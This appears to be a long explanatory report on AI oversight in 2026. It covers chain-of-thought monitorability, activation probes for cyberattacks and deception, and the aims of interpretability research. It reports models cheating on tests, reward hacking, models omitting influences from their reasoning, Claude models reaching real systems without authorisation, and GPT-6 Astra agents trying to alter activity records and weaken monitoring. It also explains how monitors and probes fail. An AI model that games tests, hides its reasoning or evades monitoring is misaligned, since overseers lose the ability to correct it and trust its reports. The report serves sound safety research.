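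An outside experiment suggests that the effect may be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating, and in some runs added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, "very tentative", and this comparison covered one environment. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it suspect so on its own. But if Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, the true effect could be larger than the 27-point difference.

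A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also make it behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, separate from the British one, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulation may attack it because it believes nobody can be hurt. Suppressing the model's representation of a test might make its behaviour safer in such a case, although doing so made behaviour worse in the blackmail test.

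### What people outside Anthropic can check

Outsiders can study natural language autoencoders because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. Repeating the findings about Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5.2 would require access to those models' activations. Anyone who pays for access to a model can run behavioural tests like peralice's, but these black-box tests cannot confirm what the evidence from a model's internals in a system card is supposed to show.

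The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The aim, according to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was to assess transparency, verifiability and reporting practices without evaluating the models directly. Reviewers can find missing results or unclear definitions this way, but they cannot tell whether a reported measurement is wrong.

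Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment remains low, but describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes". Cheema accepts that Anthropic has made a serious effort to measure evaluation awareness, but finds it unclear from the system card even how common it is. Neither writer had access to the model's internals. The August risk report also includes a review by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own product. The public version of the report is redacted, so outside readers cannot judge the full argument.

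Organisations with special access can go further, as in the British test that produced the 96% figure. METR, an independent evaluator, also tested Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with a low risk from automated AI research, which is a separate question from misalignment.

Preparing evidence for outsiders can expose mistakes. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first stage had flagged and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

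## Reading a model's written reasoning, from 2025 to GPT-6 Astra

Describing a model's activations in words is slow and requires access to the model's internals. A chain of thought is already in words, so a second model can read all of it while the first is still working. OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) explains that the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought to achieve monitorability. But Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its computation, so readers need some further reason to treat such text as evidence.

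### Why hard problems leave written traces

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which write one token at a time. To produce each token, the model passes activations up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results from lower layers, including those computed for earlier tokens, but never from higher ones. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out in tokens, which become part of the input for the tokens that follow.

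Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 300 steps, each needing the result of the previous one. Even if every layer could complete a whole step, the model could do only 60 steps before writing something. It would have to pass intermediate results through the text at least four times.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for reading a model's reasoning on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations. They argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The first claim follows from the architecture. The second relies on models, which learn language from human text, continuing to use words in the usual way. They tend to do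 so, but nothing in the architecture stops them from giving words private meanings.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model needs to write down from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. Most people, for example, need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers but not to add 7 and 5. Reasoning that a model does not need to write down may still reveal misbehaviour, but innocent-looking reasoning of this kind is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model could have done the incriminating part in its activations.

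The hope is that the worst things a model could do, such as sabotaging research or secretly copying itself to another computer, require so much planning that the model has to write some of it down. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many severe risks but call it an open question. Even on a hard task, the harmful part of the reasoning might be short enough that the model doesn't need to write it down.

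Another reason to trust written reasoning is that developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training doesn't directly reward steps that look good. In earlier experiments, models wrote things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before misbehaving.

### Hints that models do not mention

In 2025, Anthropic tested the honesty of models' written reasoning by asking a model the same question with and without a small hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. The reasoning models in the study often did not mention it. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* describes the experiment for general readers.

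The exact rate depends on how it is measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports similar tests in which a Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of keyword rules and another model classified 82.6% as faithful. On sycophancy hints, which test whether a model defers to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A keyword count also suggested that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed more than one that read the reasoning.

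Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such tests set the wrong standard. A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, they argue, since no short narrative can include everything a model computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. When given more computation for answering, the models mentioned hints in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

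METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* likewise suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for hard tasks, rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can omit a lot and still show what someone was working on. These are good reasons not to dismiss written reasoning because of the hint study. But an incomplete record is dangerous if it omits the fact that the monitor is meant to detect.

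### Training that grades the reasoning

A developer who finds "Let's hack" in a model's chain of thought might want to penalise such text in training. The model could then avoid the penalty by not hacking or by hacking without writing about it. OpenAI studied this problem in 2025 with models that cheated on programming tasks, for example by tricking the automatic tests. Monitors that read the models' reasoning caught the cheating very reliably, but Korbak and colleagues cite the study as a reason to fear that training directly on the reasoning makes it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions.

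They also describe less direct ways for training to have this effect. A penalty for long reasoning may lead a model to skip important steps. Rewarding polite final answers may also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Even a developer who uses the monitor only to find and fix loopholes in the training tasks may end up favouring models whose cheating the monitor misses, over several generations of models.

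OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought during this kind of training, but it has accidentally broken it. In a 2026 notice, OpenAI reported that the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised. These findings are reassuring about a few accidents, but they do not show how much grading would be too much.

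Some kinds of grading might even help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. In information theory, the quantity they want to increase is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The method does not use a monitor, so the model does not learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. As with natural language autoencoders, though, the formula does not require the text to be readable.

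### How OpenAI measures monitorability

By late 2025, researchers needed a way to tell whether a new model was harder to monitor than the last one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor's skill as well as on the model. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the written reasoning can omit most of the model's computation as long as it reveals the property in question.

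OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the testers change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
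- **Outcome:** the testers can measure a property of the output separately, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

The main score is called g-mean², and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released the code for computing it:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that flags 90% of the cases with the property (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the cases without it (its specificity) scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none, and one that flags each case with a 50% chance scores 0.25 on average.

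Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because a model would sometimes have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set it out. Let p₁ be the probability of the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ the probability without it. The share of hinted answers that the hint influenced is then at least

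R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the hint raises the probability from 20% to 80%, R is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The reasoning should therefore mention the hint's influence in at least 75% of those answers. If it does so in only 30%, its sensitivity score is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. The calculation works only for a group of responses and can't show whether the hint influenced any particular one.

With these measures, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. One clear exception was a test of whether a monitor could recognise sycophancy, where monitorability was very low.

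OpenAI also trained a series of models, using up to about 100 times as much computing power to pretrain some as others. A small model that reasoned at length could be almost as capable as a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power to answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing power and slight loss of capability a monitorability tax. The company trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

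Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also helped the monitor. The improvement was larger when the monitor could read the new chain of thought as well as the new answer. The models apparently revealed more in their reasoning about the question than in their answers.

### What a model can leave out of reasoning it needs

One explanation for the failures in hint tests is that the questions were easy. A model that can choose an answer without writing anything may use its chain of thought to justify the choice afterwards. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring becomes reliable once a model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, and they found almost perfect monitorability in their own experiments on hard tasks.

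Bürger and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit influences on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. They gave models difficult thyroid cases to diagnose, and counted the reasoning as necessary if the model would give the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Among correct answers with necessary reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

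A model may need to write down one part of a task but not another. In an example from the paper, a model first converts laboratory results into familiar units, which takes several written steps. It can then take the patient's age into account within a single pass through its layers. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels of need:

| Level | What the model needs the reasoning for | Monitoring |
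|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since it could answer without it | Fails in some tests |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | Fails in some tests |
| 2 | Processing the factor being monitored, which may only slightly bias many steps | Fails in some tests |
| 3 | A long run of consecutive steps mainly about that factor | Almost perfect in the Emmons experiments, which probably reached this level |

The diagnosis experiments used fairly small open models, and nothing in the task rewarded hiding a patient's sex, which a doctor may legitimately consider. They also rest on the assumption that a factor with a noticeable effect on the answer is important enough to mention. But the distinction matters for safety because a model might need thousands of words to work out how to sabotage a program and only one unwritten step to decide to do it. A monitor could then read all the technical work without learning what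 it was for.

### Why this kind of oversight may not last

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) examines how long current methods are likely to keep working, drawing on interviews with 25 experts from companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. It concludes that oversight depends on features that today's AI systems happen to have and future ones may lack. The clearest example is reasoning in readable text. Developers did not design it as a safety feature, and they have commercial reasons to replace it if something else works better.

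The report identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could degrade. For written reasoning, the most drastic would be a switch to latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as activations without having to put them into words. The experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. Models may also start storing their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, which would hide information that a monitor can now read.

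Redwood Research has proposed a way for companies to report one of these risks without publishing their designs. The proposal uses a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can complete without passing through something people can read. The 60-layer model in the example has a depth of about 60. If it ran the same layers four times before writing each token, its depth would be about 240, and it would have to write down an intermediate result only once during the 300-step problem, instead of four times.

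*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes wider reporting, with developers publishing an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, and the first is that the reasoning exists and the model needs it for complex tasks. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest condition that no longer holds shows where monitoring first failed. Such reports would fill a gap described in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, according to which developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

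### What the newest models can do without writing

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described it as more capable than its predecessors but potentially harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes more than 25 pages to monitorability, much as Korbak and colleagues had recommended a year earlier. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), OpenAI reported that the monitorability of the model's reasoning had fallen significantly. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged a decline in monitorability in its Gemini 4 Argon.

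In November, OpenAI published a study of possible causes, focusing on two abilities that could weaken monitoring. The first is how well a model solves problems when it is not allowed to write any reasoning, because a model that does this well does not need to write its steps down. The second is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning should contain. A highly controllable model can choose what to write.

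The ability to solve problems without writing improved with some changes to a model's architecture, and with lower perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Developers spend enormous sums on lowering this number, because better prediction makes a model more capable in general. If it also lets the model do more without writing, the first kind of damage to monitoring is a by-product of ordinary progress.

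draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for this connection and called on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The same post cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly before writing a token. That would give it more opaque serial depth than an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers.

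OpenAI found that the second ability, controllability, can increase with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with training on text written by other models. A year earlier, it had reported that reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two large training runs. These results are compatible because a model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily use that ability to hide anything. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

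AISI's tests of new models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, suggest how quickly this is happening. The researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working, and estimated how long each problem would take a student who does well in mathematics competitions. According to Ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

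The 40 minutes indicate how hard the problem is, not how long Astra worked on it. A student may spend most of that time looking for an approach that the model recognises at once, so the figure does not mean that Astra can do 40 minutes of hidden planning. Mathematics is also only one kind of reasoning. But a nearly sevenfold increase makes it much less safe to assume that a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

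Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, though they started from a very low level. The 13 reasoning models OpenAI tested in March 2026 followed instructions about their chains of thought in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often wrote that they were breaking an instruction and then kept breaking it. When AISI asked newer models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, they did so more successfully than earlier models but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

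Longer reasoning helps the monitor because a model that is hiding something has to avoid revealing it in every sentence. Suppose a model slips in one sentence in a thousand, and slips are independent. It has a 95% chance of writing 50 sentences without a slip, but only a 14% chance of writing 2,000 without one. If it slipped a tenth as often, the second figure would rise to 82%, so this protection could disappear quickly as models improve.

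AISI explicitly told its models to omit the content, so the tests do not show how often models do this without being told. Some models do seem to take the reader into account. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, but it was at least still writing this down or otherwise revealing it.

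Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in their technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" in May.

### The case for continuing to read the reasoning

Written reasoning still exposes serious misbehaviour, including in GPT-6 Astra, the model that has caused most concern. OpenAI reported that agents running on this model had tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of work inside the company. According to Ifeng, their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. Nobody can count any attempts that the reasoning hid and no other check detected.

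AISI expects monitoring to remain useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In its May summary, it judged that existing oversight techniques largely work well for current systems. Taylor (2026) was personally less positive, calling the present state of oversight "not great, not terrible" in a LessWrong forum post introducing *Loss of Oversight*.

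As with a clean audit, how much reassurance a chain of thought with no sign of sabotage provides depends on the detection rate, which is higher if the model needs to write down what the monitor is looking for. If sabotage requires long written reasoning and the monitor catches 90% of such plans with no false alarms, finding nothing lowers a 10% chance of sabotage to about 1%. If the model can plan without writing and the monitor catches only 20% of such plans, the chance falls only to about 8%. These detection rates are invented, but AISI's mathematics results suggest that models can do more and more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

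Finding something is useful in both situations. A monitor does not have to be very accurate if responding to an alarm takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can have the model try again when a monitor flags a suspicious action, so even frequent false alarms may be tolerable.

For harms that need little reasoning, developers have to rely on other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum safeguard, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not sufficient by itself. Deleting a company's backups looks bad whatever the model was thinking, but a subtle error in a long program may look like an honest mistake. The paper describes methods that examine activations as a promising backstop for such cases, but not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

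## Monitors that read internal activations at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic already use activations to monitor models that the public is using. The tool that needs the least computation is the probe, a small classifier that adds almost none because it runs on activations the model computes anyway. Using a second language model as capable as the first can double the computation for every conversation it monitors.

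### How a linear probe learns from labels

To train a probe that detects harmful requests, researchers collect examples and label each one 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. They run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle, as a list of numbers h. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of probes for deception, gives the formula by which a linear probe turns this list into a probability:

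p = σ(wᵀh + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight from the list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

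−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is the label. This penalty is close to zero when p is close to the label and very large when the probe is confidently wrong. The operator then picks a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm whenever p exceeds it.

Training finds whatever pattern best separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0. Because the procedure includes no definition of harm or deception, that pattern may be something that merely tends to accompany them.

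*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier research on truth and lies to find out how often this happens. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer higher.

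Nearly all the probes scored below 0.5 on this test. The one trained on the most data, 129,776 responses, scored 0.03. It apparently tracked obedience to instructions, which usually coincides with truth, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

Better-chosen training data did help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on examples that included questions the model had been told to answer wrongly, so the true answer was not always the one the model was supposed to give. The probe scored perfectly on the test with brackets, which is unsurprising because they had chosen the data for that purpose. But it also scored 0.98 at separating true from false statements when the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied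 scored near zero on deceptive ones, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The activations already contained the information, and the choice of training examples determined whether a probe detected it.

Researchers can correct only for the misleading cues they have thought of. On one of Google's open models, an earlier probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for such cues but scored 0.17 when the model was playing characters.

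### Probes for cyberattacks in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard for any classifier because attackers' questions resemble those of security engineers, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The results informed the probes that Google has since put into its Gemini products.

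The simplest probe they tried computes wᵀh for every token and averages the results. They compared it with a design of their own and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to judge the same requests.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
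| Flags ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in the long prompts because averaging the token scores dilutes the attack. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, for an average of +10. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average falls to about −1, as if the request were not there. The long test prompts were about this size, and the probe had been trained only on short ones.

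Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution, but among 900,000 tokens, at least one is likely to score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources.

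The compromise solved the problem of length, but the probe was still unreliable on some unfamiliar inputs. It missed about a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that no single method was best on every type of input they tested.

The researchers combined each method's errors into one figure, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. They consider the two comparable because the margins of error are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also tested the two together, using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. This did slightly better than either alone, though again within wide margins of error.

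### A hundred harmful uses in ten million

When harmful uses are rare, even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that people use a model 10 million times a day and that 100 of those uses are harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful uses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 95 harmful uses among about 10,000 false alarms, so the probability that any given alarm is real is

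95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

More generally, if r is the share of uses that are harmful, s the share of those that the probe catches and f the share of harmless uses that it wrongly flags, the probability is

sr / [sr + f(1 − r)]

When r is this small, improving s barely raises the probability that a flag is correct. Catching all 100 harmful uses would raise it only to 1%, while cutting f by 90% would raise it to 8.7%. The example also assumes a lower false-alarm rate than Google measured. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms a day.

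It would be unfair to close someone's account on the strength of one such alarm. The probe has still reduced the search from 10 million uses to about 10,000, and a more expensive monitor can check those for a thousandth of the cost of reading everything. If the second check were Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its error rates from Google's tests, it would confirm about 87 of the 95 harmful uses. The number of false alarms left would depend on what the probe had wrongly flagged:

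| What the probe wrongly flagged | False alarms after the second check | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts (Flash flags 0.3%) | 30 | 74% |
| Harmless security questions (Flash flags 14.1%) | 1,409 | 5.8% |

The second row is probably closer to what would happen, because a probe's false alarms are not a random sample of the traffic. Many will be security questions that are also hard for the second monitor to classify.

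A second check of this kind also cannot catch the five harmful uses that the probe missed. Google's arrangement can catch some, because Flash also reads uncertain cases that the probe alone would have let through. But Flash then has to read 8% of 10 million prompts a day, or 800,000, which costs far more.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different first check that Anthropic uses. After each reply, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, and it answers with a few words and a priority score. This check produces text rather than a reading of activations, but like a probe, it needs little extra compute because it reuses computation that the model has already done. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful,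 and 94% of the high-priority ones. In the example of 10 million uses, a 1% rate would produce 100,000 false alarms, which is why the priority score matters. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it does not account for harm that both miss. Since June, however, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

Any of these monitors may do worse in practice than in tests, because probes can fail when a user or the model itself tries to defeat them.

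### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than a request for malware, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They then checked in the chains of thought that the models held the beliefs they denied.

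The researchers tested two probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. When models lied because a prompt told them to, the three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 models that had learned to lie in training, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than chance. A monitor that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

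Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several. The detectors cannot support a claim such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe it has this goal", the sort of claim a safety argument needs. The researchers also found a mistake in the code behind an influential earlier result that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold set correctly, the probe caught 73.2%.

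Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, using more data and larger probes. They used 163,016 transcripts, almost all containing either an honest statement or a lie that a reader could recognise from the transcript alone. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a secret task alongside their real one. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The best AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language-model monitor, which cost far more to run. That monitor was given the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the comparison applies to a future in which the reasoning is no longer informative.

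A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to manage. If it wrongly flags 1% of steps, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice.

They also tried the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the British study. The AUROC was above 90% for five and only 63% for the worst. But a much simpler method did about as well, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probes. It compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie. It is therefore unclear how much the probes added in these cases.

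The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, no more than it flagged among honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free users, may not "believe" it has the goal. A probe can detect only an active belief, so an auditor who questions a model in the wrong role may find nothing.

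### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Training a probe requires someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders were meant to remove that requirement by listing a model's features without labels, and Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 developing them. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not, according to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. Attempts to remove knowledge from models with sparse autoencoders also gave poor results. In 2025, Kramár and other members of the team announced in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that they were giving this research a lower priority.

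The team thinks it could have learned this sooner. For months it had judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations from a small number of features. The score improved, but nobody knew what practical use the improvement had. The team still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal representation of whether it can recall any facts about a person. For a known target, it recommends collecting examples instead.

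In December 2025 the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its aim. It now chooses problems with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. One of its reasons was the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the best way to suppress the model's recognition of tests used a direction from a single pair of prompts rather than sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years. Five of the eight people who signed the December statement also worked on the Gemini probes, which fit the new approach closely.

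In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more ambitious goal in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*: interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is the number of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real targets or tried to cover up their actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning may not show this.

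Translating activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, is proving feasible, and Anthropic runs monitors built on such tools in production. Lindsey says the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's goal could still be met, because the deadline has not passed and a monitor that detects most problems could still miss too many to work alone. But Anthropic can measure the share of problems its tools detect only for problems it already knows about, such as planted ones.

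### Objections to the change

Some researchers think DeepMind's team drew the wrong lesson. One argued, in a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin, the critic said, could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. The critic fears that much of the field has settled for small reductions in risk and no longer tries to understand intelligence. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can add up to a large reduction in risk. Another commenter, who had doubted this kind of interpretability for years, welcomed the change and called the disappointing results "entirely foreseeable".

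A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers keep only the tools that beat black-box methods on some measure, they will discard tools that improve understanding without improving the measure. The post also argues that natural language autoencoders fall short on both performance and understanding, because they can invent the thoughts they are meant to reveal, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

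Invented details do more harm in a monitor than in an investigation. Researchers running an investigation can check a description against other evidence, but a monitor on live traffic has to act on thousands of descriptions a day, and every invented thought that looks dangerous adds to the false alarms.

The critics can also cite recent evidence that most neurons have one main function, which came from the kind of basic research they want to protect. DeepMind's team does not ask anyone to stop such research. It regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but wants people to judge it by practical results, like everything else. The critics reject that condition because they doubt that anyone can measure the practical value of a discovery before making it.

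## Bias audits in hiring: New York City's law and tests of language models

A fairness audit compares how often a system selects people from different groups, so the auditor does not need to know how the system works. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits for commercial hiring software.

### What Local Law 144 requires

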